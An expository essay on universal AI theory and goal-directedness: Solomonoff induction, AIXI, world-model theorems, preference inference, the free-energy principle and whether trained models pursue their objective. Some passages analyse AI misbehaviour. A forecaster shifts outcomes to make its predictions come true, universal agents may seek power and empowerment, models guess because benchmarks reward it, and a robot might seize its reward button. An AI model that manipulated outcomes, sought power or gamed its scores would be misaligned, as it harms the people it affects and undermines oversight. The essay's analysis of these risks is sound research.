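The predictor comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964. *Solomonoff induction* treats every program that a computer could run as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program that is $\ell$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. As data arrive, the method discards the programs whose output doesn't match and predicts with the rest. In the notation of Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, the probability of a string $z$ is

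$$M(z) = \sum_{p\,:\,\text{output begins with } z} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Suppose that a squirrel records each morning whether the feeder is empty (0) or full (1), and that only three programs exist. So far the squirrel has recorded 0101.

| Program's output | Length | Starting weight | Matches 0101? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000000… | 2 bits | 1/4 | no |
| 0101010… | 3 bits | 1/8 | yes |
| 0101111… | 5 bits | 1/32 | yes |

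Of the two remaining programs, only the shorter predicts an empty feeder the next morning. It has four times the weight of the longer one, so the squirrel should expect an empty feeder with probability 80%.

With all programs included, Solomonoff's predictor has a total surprise at most $\ell$ bits higher than that of any rival that an $\ell$-bit program can carry out, however long the data go on. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe how the feeder works, a squirrel that starts out ignorant and predicts this way accumulates at most 1,000 bits more surprise over its life than one born knowing. This predictor is the ideal compressor from Sutskever's argument in another form. But *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* notes that Solomonoff solved the problem of induction only for cases such as weather forecasting, where the agent can't influence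 what it predicts.

### Adding a planner

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take in the agent's actions and produce observations and rewards. Let $\nu$ be one such environment, $K(\nu)$ the length of the shortest program for it, and $V_\nu^\pi$ the return that policy $\pi$ can expect there. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value of

$$\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_\nu^\pi.$$

AIXI needs no separate term for curiosity, because information that leads to better choices later is already valuable to it. The same was true of the reward maximiser in the two-move maze. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI therefore stops exploring once it is sure enough about its environment.

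AIXI's planner needs a predictor to compare actions. The predictor would work equally well without a reward, but it doesn't supply a goal, so every action would then have the same value.

Acting also weakens the guarantee. Hutter writes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that active systems such as game players "cannot be reduced to induction systems", and that no active agent can have a bound like the predictor's. A predictor that guesses wrongly loses a few bits and can guess again, but an agent's mistake can be permanent. Suppose a squirrel has to choose between two doors, one leading to food for life and the other to a trap it can't escape. Whichever door it picks, there is a possible world in which it picked wrongly, and nothing it learns afterwards will help.

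Hutter proves that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. This is a weak guarantee, because a policy could meet it by being the best in one odd environment and performing very badly in all the others. The main argument that AIXI is optimal is that it has the highest average return when simpler environments are given more weight.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

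Shane Legg and Hutter turned this average into a definition of intelligence. An agent's score is its expected return summed over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

Suppose there are only two environments, one with a 3-bit program and one with a 5-bit program. An agent that earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second scores $0.9/8 + 0.1/32$, or about 0.116. A second agent with the opposite results scores about 0.041. But program length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of universal computer. In a language that swaps the two lengths, the second agent scores higher.

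The usual reply is that a fixed-length interpreter can translate any program from one language into another, so the choice of language changes program lengths by only a limited amount. This is a good reply for prediction, because a bad choice adds a fixed number of bits to the total loss, and data eventually make up for it. The reply is less convincing for action. In some languages, the shortest programs describe worlds where leaving the nest is fatal, and a squirrel that used such a language would stay in the nest and never see evidence that it was wrong. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language may matter in practice, and that performance averaged over all computable worlds may not be what people want from an AI in our world.

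No computer can calculate AIXI's choices or the Legg–Hutter score exactly. Hutter designed a version that does at least as well as any agent limited to time $t$ and space $l$, but its computing time grows as $t \cdot 2^l$, which is about $10^{30}$ times $t$ for $l = 100$ bits. Genewein and colleagues think that training a very large next-token predictor may be a practical way to approximate the predicting half of AIXI. Following AIXI's design would then mean adding explicit search and planning, though they leave open how far reinforcement learning already teaches language models to plan.

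### Predicting returns instead of the world

Reward maximisation may need less prediction than AIXI uses. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIQI, an agent that has no model of its environment and uses universal induction to predict only the return that will follow each action. A squirrel that worked this way might predict that the left branch is worth 0.8 without predicting what it will find there. The paper proves that AIQI eventually comes within a chosen margin of the best possible return, as long as the truth is among its hypotheses. All earlier agents with such a proof, including AIXI, used a model of the environment.

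AIQI shows that an agent with one fixed reward can do well in the long run without predicting its observations. It still predicts something else, so it doesn't show that prediction is unnecessary.

### What a competent agent's choices reveal

An agent that can pursue many different goals has to know more. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can recover how the environment works from such an agent's policy alone. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent sees the current state and chooses its actions deterministically. It accepts goals of up to $n$ sequential steps, including either-or goals, and for each goal its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible.

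The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a squirrel's leap from the fence to the feeder succeeds 70% of the time, and an observer wants to find that number. The observer gives the squirrel the goal of making ten leaps and either succeeding more than $r$ times or succeeding at most $r$ times. The squirrel commits to one option with its first move, for example by touching the left or the right fence post. With $r = 6$, "more than 6" has a 65% chance. With $r = 7$, "at most 7" has a 62% chance. A perfect squirrel therefore switches from "more than" to "at most" at $r = 7$, and the observer can infer that about seven leaps in ten succeed.

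If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ is the observer's estimate, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the squirrel's leap and an agent that always does as well as possible, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.065 when goals have up to 101 steps, and 0.0065 when they have up to 10,001. Even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, the error is at most about 0.02 at the longer length. The bound is less informative for rare events. If a branch breaks once in a thousand landings, the bound at 101 steps is 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so a squirrel can be competent at that length without knowing about the risk.

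Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

A second theorem covers agents that are good only at goals they can achieve with their next move. An observer can learn nothing about the individual probabilities from watching such an agent. A squirrel that always takes the move most likely to land it on the feeder shows which move that is, but it would behave the same way whether that move's chance of success was 90% or 20%.

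An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt concerns changes to the environment rather than to the goal. Levine illustrates it with a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that it makes a cold room colder. An agent that kept succeeding after many such rewirings would have to track what each mechanism does, and an observer who knew its utility function could recover an approximate causal model from its choices. Adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

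### Why this isn't evidence of a model in the head

Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The squirrel could pass every test with a list of the points at which it switches bets, one for each transition. That list contains the probabilities in another form, but it needn't contain anything like a map or an explanation of why leaps fail. The recovered model also covers only what happens from one step to the next, and a network could learn that much about planets without learning Newton's law.

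Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose at random or can't see the whole state, if their success rate is more than half the best possible. (At exactly half, an agent could toss a coin for every bet and reveal nothing.) The paper also shows how little thought the result requires of an agent. It applies even to an agent that can't see at all. The best policy for such an agent is to choose a bet on its first move and then move at random, since it will eventually make the required number of leaps by chance, so the bet is the only thing it has to work out.

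This odd result depends on the goals referring to the true state of the world and having no time limit. Because they refer to the true state, the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If they referred to what the agent observes, a blind agent could do perfectly well without knowing how the world works. Cifuentes thinks that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

The theorem only partly supports the claim that maximising reward requires a world model. It applies to an agent that can pursue any of a large family of goals on request, whereas the agent in "Reward is Enough" has a single reward throughout its life. A squirrel that only seeks food, for example, never has to bet on how many of its next ten leaps will fail. AIQI also has a single reward, so it is consistent with the theorem.

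Richens and colleagues' result is still much stronger than the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite for the idea that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, that theorem shows only that an agent which minimises the entropy of its environment follows a deterministic policy, which could be to do the same thing in every state. The theorem is therefore not enough to support Friston's remark that an agent is a model of its world rather than having one.

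### Sutton and Patel on whether prediction is a goal

Sutton and Patel discussed the opposite question, whether prediction can supply a goal, in September 2025. Sutton called having a goal "the essence of intelligence" and asked Patel to agree that language models have none. He rejected next-token prediction as a goal because it doesn't change the world, and Patel accepted that it isn't a goal about the external world. Sutton made the stronger claim that a system that only predicts, however accurately, has no substantive goal.

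Sutton's underlying complaint is that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so there is nothing to learn from after training. With a model of the world, one can predict what will happen and then see whether it does. Patel objected that next-token prediction works the same way. Sutton replied that the next token is an action, because it is what the model should say, rather than the world's response.

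Each of them is right about a different stage. During training, the next token comes from a text that someone else wrote, so it is an observation. When people use the model, it produces the next token itself, and that token affects the user's reply and everything the model reads afterwards. Next-token training never scores these effects, so it gives the model no reason to steer a conversation, although later training might. Patel gave the example of a model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seems to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton accepted that such a model is in some way given the goal of finding a proof, but he considered mathematics a special case, because the consequences of an action in the physical world have to be learned.

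Sutton's preferred agent depends heavily on prediction. It has a policy, a value function, a way of constructing its current state from its sensations, and a model that predicts the results of its actions. Sutton said of the model, "It's not learned from reward." The agent learns it from everything it senses, of which reward is only a small part. Sutton would also include the agent's growing understanding of its environment in the reward. So Sutton and Patel agree that prediction can supply most of an agent's knowledge, but they disagree about whether predicting human text is a good way to begin.

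### Predictions that change what they predict

Sutton's objection fails if a prediction affects its own outcome. Suppose a respected forecaster publishes the probability that a bank will fail. Worried customers withdraw their money, so the true chance of failure is 10% plus 0.8 times the published figure. Machine-learning researchers call this *performative prediction*. Three possible forecasts compare as follows:

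| Published chance of failure | True chance | Expected surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 13.2% | 0.66 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit |
| 96% | 86.8% | 0.66 bits |

Only the 50% forecast is correct, and it has the highest expected surprise of the three. A forecaster that chose its forecasts to minimise surprise would publish about 4% or about 96%, because either one makes the outcome easier to predict. Minimising surprise would give it no reason to choose one over the other, although one usually saves the bank and the other usually ruins it.

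The forecaster's behaviour depends on how it learns. Suppose it publishes 10%, sees that 18% of such banks fail, and changes its forecast to 18%. The next group of banks then fails 24.4% of the time. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 50%, where the forecast settles. This forecaster treats each batch of results as fixed, as next-token training treats its text, and never tries to influence anything. Suppose another forecaster, also trained on accuracy, tried different figures and kept whichever gave the lowest surprise. Unlike the first, it would have a reason to act on the world, and its forecast would end up near 4% or 96%.

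Prediction can therefore supply a limited goal, a preference for predictable outcomes. This is the dark-room problem again, except that the forecaster makes its surroundings predictable instead of moving somewhere predictable. The goal doesn't specify which predictable outcome to bring about, so someone who wants the bank to survive has to add that preference.

### Agents that predict themselves

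Several recent theories bring AIXI's two parts closer together. Self-AIXI replaces most of the planning with predictions of the agent's own behaviour. It weights many policies by how well they have predicted its past actions, estimates the return from each possible action if it then carries on as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate. In the two-move maze, a squirrel values reading the cue at 1 if it expects to follow it. If it expects to enter an arm at random, it values reading the cue at 0.5 and takes the snack, worth 0.6, instead, so it may never find out that it could have followed the cue. Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI under suitable conditions, but it has to explore enough first, and it still needs a reward to compare actions.

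Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, try to find a motive for exploration within this scheme. *Empowerment* is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens next. A squirrel whose four possible moves lead to four different places has 2 bits of empowerment, while one in a closed box has none. They add a KL divergence between the best policy and the agent's prediction of its own behaviour, and show that an approximate measure of empowerment equals true empowerment minus this divergence. As the agent learns, the divergence shrinks to zero and the approximate measure rises. They conclude that universal agents maximise empowerment and may seek power for its own sake as well as to get more reward.

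The equation does not support the full conclusion. When the divergence reaches zero, the approximate measure equals the empowerment the agent already had, which may be very little. A squirrel in a closed box that predicts its own behaviour perfectly still has no empowerment, and nothing in the equation would make it leave. The original Self-AIXI also has no divergence term, so this interpretation applies to an extended version of the agent.

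Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, have the agent predict its own actions together with its observations, as parts of one universe. AIXI can't do this because its hypotheses are all computable and it isn't, so it can't consider a world that contains itself or another AIXI. This changes what the agent should do when it meets a copy of itself. Suppose two copies of a program must each choose whether to share food, and each gets a reward of 3 if both share, 1 if neither does, and 4 for keeping its food while the other shares. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed will keep its food, and both end up with 1. Meulemans and colleagues' agent takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, so it shares and gets 3. Its predictions make cooperation possible, but it cooperates because doing so brings more reward.

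*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) leaves AIXI's predictor mostly unchanged and replaces the reward with a utility function over whole histories. This can be almost any function, including one that is higher for more surprising histories, which makes the agent seek knowledge. The main restriction is continuity, which means that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, if a squirrel has one nut and eating it on day $t$ is worth $1 - 1/t$, waiting one more day is always better, but a squirrel that always waits never eats the nut.

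Some hypotheses stop making predictions at some point. This can be interpreted to mean either that the agent dies or that it doesn't know what comes next. For the second interpretation, Wyeth and Hutter consider an agent that assumes the worst possible continuation. If death counts as zero and rewards can be zero but never negative, the two interpretations give the same values. But if every reward is negative, an agent that interprets the end of predictions as death will try to die, while an agent with the same predictor that assumes the worst will not.

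## When the claim that a system maximises something can be tested

If an agent's utility can be almost any function of its history, as Wyeth and Hutter allow, a theorist can always find one that fits what the agent does. Suppose a squirrel ignores walnuts and walks into walls. A reward of 1 for exactly those actions, and 0 for any others, makes it a perfect reward maximiser. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define this reward for any policy that always takes the same action $\pi(s)$ in state $s$:

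$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a squirrel acts partly at random, the reward $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$ makes its behaviour optimal for a maximum-entropy agent with β = 1. A similar reward turns one language model into another.

A goal distribution is just as easy to supply. Suppose a squirrel's leaps land it on the feeder 60% of the time and on the ground 40% of the time. If its goal distribution has these same probabilities, landing on the ground 40% of the time is part of the goal, and leaping has a risk of zero, the lowest possible.

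Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, use prior beliefs of this kind to replace rewards. They start with the policy that maximises some reward and give the agent a firm belief that the world will change as it would under that policy. An agent that acts to avoid surprise then follows the policy. The construction never uses the fact that the policy was a good one, so it would work equally well for the squirrel that walks into walls. (It needs actions with fairly predictable results, however. If the leaping squirrel could also climb to the feeder without ever falling, climbing would have an expected surprise of 0.51 nats and leaping 0.67, so it would climb.)

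*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) claims that any reinforcement-learning agent that meets its assumptions behaves like an active-inference agent with some implicit predictions and preferences. The paper interprets the probability of a course of events, given the agent's past, as the agent's preference for it, so if hawks chase a squirrel every morning, the squirrel counts as preferring to be chased.

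### The complete class theorem

Supporters of active inference often cite the *complete class theorem*, which goes back to Wald's work in the 1940s. It concerns decision rules that are *admissible*, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Suppose a squirrel hears a rustle and has three options, with these costs:

| | If it's a hawk | If it's the wind |
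|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 |
| Flee | 1 | 1 |
| Stay and squeal | 12 | 1 |

Squealing is inadmissible because staying quietly leads to a smaller loss in both cases, so no belief about hawks makes squealing the best choice. Staying is best if the squirrel thinks the probability of a hawk is below 10%, and fleeing is best if it is above that. More generally, by the theorem, every admissible rule is the best one for some prior belief, given the losses and under some technical conditions.

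In *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022) conclude from the theorem that any neural network that minimises a cost function can be viewed as performing Bayesian inference. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't specify the generative model, so they derive one for one class of two-layer networks and identify which of the network's constants correspond to prior beliefs. This derivation is much more informative than the theorem, because an experimenter could change one of the constants and check whether the network's inferences become biased as predicted.

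The theorem shows only that a suitable prior exists, not that the squirrel's brain contains it or calculates with it. The prior and the costs aren't unique either, as Friston, Adams and Montague point out. Suppose one squirrel puts the probability of a hawk at 20% and the cost of staying when there is one at 10. Its expected cost of staying is 2, the same as for a squirrel that puts the probability at 2% and the cost at 100. Both flee from every rustle, although the first thinks a hawk is more likely and the second thinks staying near one is worse. If the theorist may choose the costs as well as the prior, they can make even squealing optimal by giving it a cost of 0 and every other action a cost of 1.

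### Separating goals from mistakes

Animals and people also make mistakes, so an observer has to work out which of their actions serve their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's biases. They assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state. Even then, a squirrel that usually eats walnuts and leaves bark fits all these descriptions:

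| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| likes walnuts | sensible, with some lapses |
| 1 for whatever the squirrel does, 0 otherwise | takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for whatever the squirrel does, 0 otherwise | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| 0 for everything | does the same thing whatever the reward |
| dislikes walnuts | does what the sensible planner would do with the opposite reward |

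An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest description, and Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program. Suppose that the shortest program for the squirrel's whole policy has 10,000 bits. A reward and planner that produce this policy can't take many fewer bits, because running the planner on the reward gives the policy. But a program for the policy needs only a few more lines to become a planner that ignores its reward. That description might take 10,050 bits, so it is close to the shortest possible. The squirrel that hates walnuts and plans backwards takes only slightly more bits than the sensible one, because reversing both parts is a short operation. (Someone could devise a programming language in which these steps were long, but it would be a strange one.)

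They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible description is longer than the degenerate ones because it has to specify which actions are mistakes. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible description would have to state how much of each price was due to bias and how much to taste. The argument is plausible for people but less so for a chess program, whose shortest description may well be a search for checkmate. In that case, the sensible description would be as simple as the degenerate ones, and simplicity could not be used to choose between them.

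If an agent always plans perfectly, watching it in enough environments reveals its reward, except for the reward's scale and an added constant. This doesn't work for an agent with unknown biases. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that if two theories always make the same predictions, no data can change their relative probability, and either can be used for prediction. But a keeper who wants to give a squirrel what it likes needs to know which theory is right. People make such judgements about each other all the time, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* about what others probably want and what counts as a mistake. For example, hardly anyone who saw a squirrel slide down a greased pole would conclude that it wanted to fall.

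### Principles that no experiment can refute

Many defenders of the free-energy principle accept that no experiment could refute it. They compare it with the principle of least action in physics, which determines a body's path from its energies. To predict when an acorn thrown straight up at 10 metres a second will come down, a physicist must also specify the forces on it. The principle then gives a time of about two seconds, which can be checked with a stopwatch. If the prediction failed, physicists would revise the forces and keep the principle. Similarly, the LessWrong entry on the free-energy principle treats it as mathematics, but says people can test whether its assumptions hold for a given system and how that system minimises free energy.

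Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, calls it a category mistake to ask whether the free-energy principle is true. On this view, a scientific model consists of a mathematical structure and an interpretation, and the principle is only a structure. For example, Alfred Lotka proposed equations for chemical reactions in 1910, and Vito Volterra used equivalent equations in 1926 to explain why predatory fish had multiplied in the Adriatic when fishing almost stopped during the First World War. Counts of fish could refute Volterra's explanation, but not the equations.

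This is a good defence against the charge that the principle is unscientific, but it makes the principle less useful as an explanation. Volterra's explanation works because it specifies which fish eat which, information the equations don't contain. If the free-energy principle is only a structure, a successful model of a squirrel's eye movements supports that model and not the principle. Some defenders seem to accept this. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) calls the idea that an object performs inference a "useful explanatory fiction". Da Costa and colleagues, in their 2020 synthesis, describe derivations that assume a steady state is "stipulatively true" and conclude that the system will appear to behave optimally.

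Being a tautology isn't a fault in itself. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* points out that every proved theorem is an unfalsifiable tautology too, and contrasts the principle with hypotheses about particular brain systems, which might be false. The generality of active inference can also be a weakness, because a framework that can express every optimisation scheme can describe an animal without showing which scheme the animal uses. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) presents most, and arguably all, normative optimisation schemes as special cases of active inference.

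Friston, Adams and Montague, like Roitblat, think it is circular to explain behaviour by reward, because value is just whatever optimal behaviour maximises. They think explaining behaviour by prior beliefs avoids this circularity, because slower processes, such as learning and natural selection, optimise those beliefs. But Silver and colleagues explain the origin of an animal's reward in much the same way, so this argument doesn't favour either theory.

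The reward hypothesis excludes some preferences, such as those that violate transitivity. Levine gives the example of a squirrel that prefers acorns to berries, berries to bark and bark to acorns. It will give something up for each trade around the cycle and end up with less than it started with. However, a defender could remove the cycle by counting an acorn offered instead of bark as a different outcome from an acorn offered instead of berries. The hypothesis therefore rules out preferences only if its defenders decide in advance what counts as the same outcome.

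### Four conditions for a test

The theorist should choose a specific objective before seeing the behaviour, such as the weight of food a squirrel eats per hour, because no behaviour could disprove the claim that the squirrel maximises something. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the theorist also has to specify how well the squirrel plans. Otherwise, any failure to maximise food could count as a planning mistake.

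A comparison between objectives should penalise complicated ones. Suppose a squirrel makes 100 choices between two nuts and takes the heavier one 90 times. A reward made to fit each choice needs 100 bits, one per choice. The hypothesis that the squirrel prefers heavier nuts but errs one time in ten needs about 47 bits to encode the choices and perhaps another 20 to state the hypothesis, so it is preferred with a total of about 67. After only 20 choices, the fitted reward would be preferred, because it would need 20 bits and the hypothesis about 29. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead excludes the agent's own actions from what the objective can depend on, so the objective cannot reward an action simply for being the one the agent took.

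A complexity penalty doesn't show that the squirrel has heavy nuts as a goal, because "it picks up the heavier nut" describes a habit just as briefly. Predicting behaviour in a new situation can distinguish a goal from a habit. If the keeper seals the heavier nut in a glass jar, a squirrel with the habit will keep scratching at the glass, while one that wants food will learn to take the lighter nut. The reward function that assigns 1 to each observed action makes no prediction here, because it doesn't specify a reward for actions involving jars.

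The most informative test is to intervene on the supposed objective, or on what the agent must do to achieve it. This can distinguish the two squirrels that flee from every rustle. The keeper moves them to an aviary where hawks cause 5% of the rustles and gives them time to learn this. Staying now has an expected loss of 0.5 for the squirrel that assigns a loss of 10 to meeting a hawk, and 5 for the one that assigns a loss of 100. Fleeing still has a loss of 1, so the first squirrel stays and the other flees. The test assumes that both squirrels learn the true frequency. This is a normative assumption, but an ordinary one, and the keeper can check it separately. If the experimenter already knows the agent's goal, the point at which the agent switches options reveals its beliefs instead, as with Richens and colleagues' bets. Experiments on animals and AI systems have used both kinds of intervention.

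### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turn the question into a measurement, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It is the improvement in predicting a system's actions that comes from assuming it pursues a given utility, compared with assuming it acts at random. For a chosen utility, they consider the maximum-entropy policy $\pi_\beta$ for every preference strength β, which covers agents of every level of competence. In an environment where the agent sees the state, the measure is

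$$\mathrm{MEG}(\pi) = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\Big)\Big]$$

where $n$ is the number of available actions.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also gives the correct direction a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2$, or −0.50. Random guessing scores $\ln 0.5$, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum, and one that moved at random would score 0. The score can also be read as the strength of the evidence that the mouse is seeking cheese. After 20 moves by the 80% mouse, the data would typically favour that hypothesis over random movement by about 47 to 1, before any allowance for having chosen β to fit.

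Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same policy. A mouse that always ran *away* from the cheese would also score 0.69, since β can be negative. The same ambiguity arises with Armstrong and Mindermann's walnut-hating squirrel. MacDermott and colleagues mention that giving a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance would distinguish the two mice, which assumes that agents don't choose actions to minimise their own utility.

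A system always scores zero for a utility it can't affect, which fits Sutton's objection to calling next-token prediction a goal. But a language model's outputs affect its loss, so it could still score highly for keeping that loss low.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal without the wind blowing it off a cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The best policy's score for the true reward fell, because more policies now did well, so success was weaker evidence that an agent was pursuing that reward. However, when they used a neural network to search for the best-fitting utility, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted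 its behaviour better than the reward it had been given.

They also prove that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as highly for the earlier outcome as for the later one. A squirrel that goes to the feeder only for food will therefore appear to want to be at the feeder for its own sake. In such cases the measure can't distinguish means from ends, so it can't show whether an animal pursues food, survival or reproduction.

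The score also depends on which variables the researcher includes. If the utility can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because the utility can again assign a reward of 1 to every action the system takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own output text would reveal little. Leaving out the variable that the system's behaviour is actually directed towards makes the score misleadingly low.

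Finally, the measure covers only the situations that the system's policy leads it into. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and take them into different parts of the environment. A utility may also predict behaviour well only because it coincides with the real goal in those situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest using interventions to tell such cases apart. Researchers could also reverse-engineer the algorithm that a network has learned to see which outcomes it optimises for, but in 2024 MacDermott and colleagues considered that research not yet mature enough to rely on.

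## Whether trained systems pursue the objective they were trained on

Developers know which objective they trained a language model on, because they wrote the code that computes it, but they don't automatically know what the model pursues. People who call a language model "just a next-token predictor" treat its training objective as a description of how it thinks.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, calls this a confusion of levels. He argues that people have much the same levels as AI systems:

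| Level | In a person | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What set up the learning | evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction | a company, which wants profit |
| How the learning works | largely by predicting the next sensation | largely by predicting the next token |
| What the learning produced | concepts, a world model, ways of doing sums | probably much the same |
| How that runs | odd patterns of activity in neurons | odd patterns of activity in a network |

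A child learns to add partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". An adult adding up a bill carries the one without thinking about what a teacher would say next, or about reproduction, which is what evolution selected for.

Alexander's evidence about AI comes from researchers at Anthropic, who studied how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. The network has to track how many characters it has used and compare that with the length of a line. A separate internal feature for every count would take 100 features for a 100-character line, and a single feature that grew with the count would be too coarse. Claude instead represents the counts along a helix in six dimensions, and compares two counts by rotating one helix against another. Training on prediction produced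 this mechanism, but the mechanism itself measures lengths.

This is a good argument against inferring how a model thinks from its training. The comparison with people relies partly on predictive coding, which Alexander calls a close but inexact analogue of next-token training. The argument would hold without it, because evolution already shows that the levels can differ, though not that they always do. Someone who has read Darwin, for example, could decide to have as many children as possible, which would make evolution's criterion that person's goal too.

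### Where prediction shows through

A training objective can also affect how a system behaves when the system doesn't pursue it. In "Embers of Autoregression" (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues looked for such effects. One task was to decode a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "squirrel" becomes "fdhveery". The rule is the same for every message, and a program of a few lines can apply it without error. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was probable text, but only 13% when it was improbable.

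Bayes' rule gives one way to understand this. Suppose the model's reading of the letters favours the true word over a more common word by 20 to 1, but the more common word is 100 times as probable at that point in a sentence. The combined odds are then 5 to 1 for the wrong word. If the model read the letters well enough to favour the true word by a million to one, the same bias would not change its answer.

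Better reasoning should therefore shrink the effect even if the bias remains, and McCoy and colleagues found roughly that in 2024. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 decoded 92% of the probable messages and 47% of the improbable ones, and it needed less reasoning for the probable ones. Both sets of figures are now out of date. A current AI agent can write and run a short program to decode the message, which gives the right answer whether or not the bias remains.

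The cipher errors aren't a sign that GPT-4 was trying to predict text. In a document that contains a coded message and its solution, the best prediction is the correct solution, so the errors would raise the model's loss. They are more like the accent of a native Polish speaker, who may pronounce English words in a Polish way without trying to speak Polish.

Hallucinations, which are plausible false statements, have a similar origin. In "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues trace them to two stages of a model's development. The first is next-token training. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it failed to learn. But a base model gets a low loss by matching human writing, and people who write about a birthday usually give a date, so the model tends to give one too. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a base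 model's probabilities are well calibrated, its error rate on such facts will be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who realised that the share of things seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new.

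The second stage is testing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a mistake or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than an honest admission of ignorance earns. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold $t$, and taking off $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. With $t = 0.75$ a mistake costs 3 points, so a model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right expects

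$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

points, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.75.

If guessing raises scores, developers who train and choose models for high scores will tend to get models that guess. Such a model could have learned to guess simply because training rewarded guessing, without having a high score as its goal.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimisation target. *Two notions of a goal* discusses this claim and distinguishes a success metric, which learning uses to change an agent, from a target state, which the agent tries to bring about. After training ends, the metric no longer affects the model, but the model can still pursue its target states. People keep learning while they pursue theirs, so the two kinds of goal are easy to confuse in people.

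Turner's argument starts from how learning works. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts litter in a bin. The learning rule strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and those were about litter and bins. The robot may later find out what the button does, but that gives it little reason to seize the button, because pressing it would gradually train the robot to press the button instead of picking up litter.

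Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself, so it need not produce systems that pursue reward. If the bin is the only red object in a robot's training environment, training favours a robot that heads for red things exactly as much as one that heads for bins.

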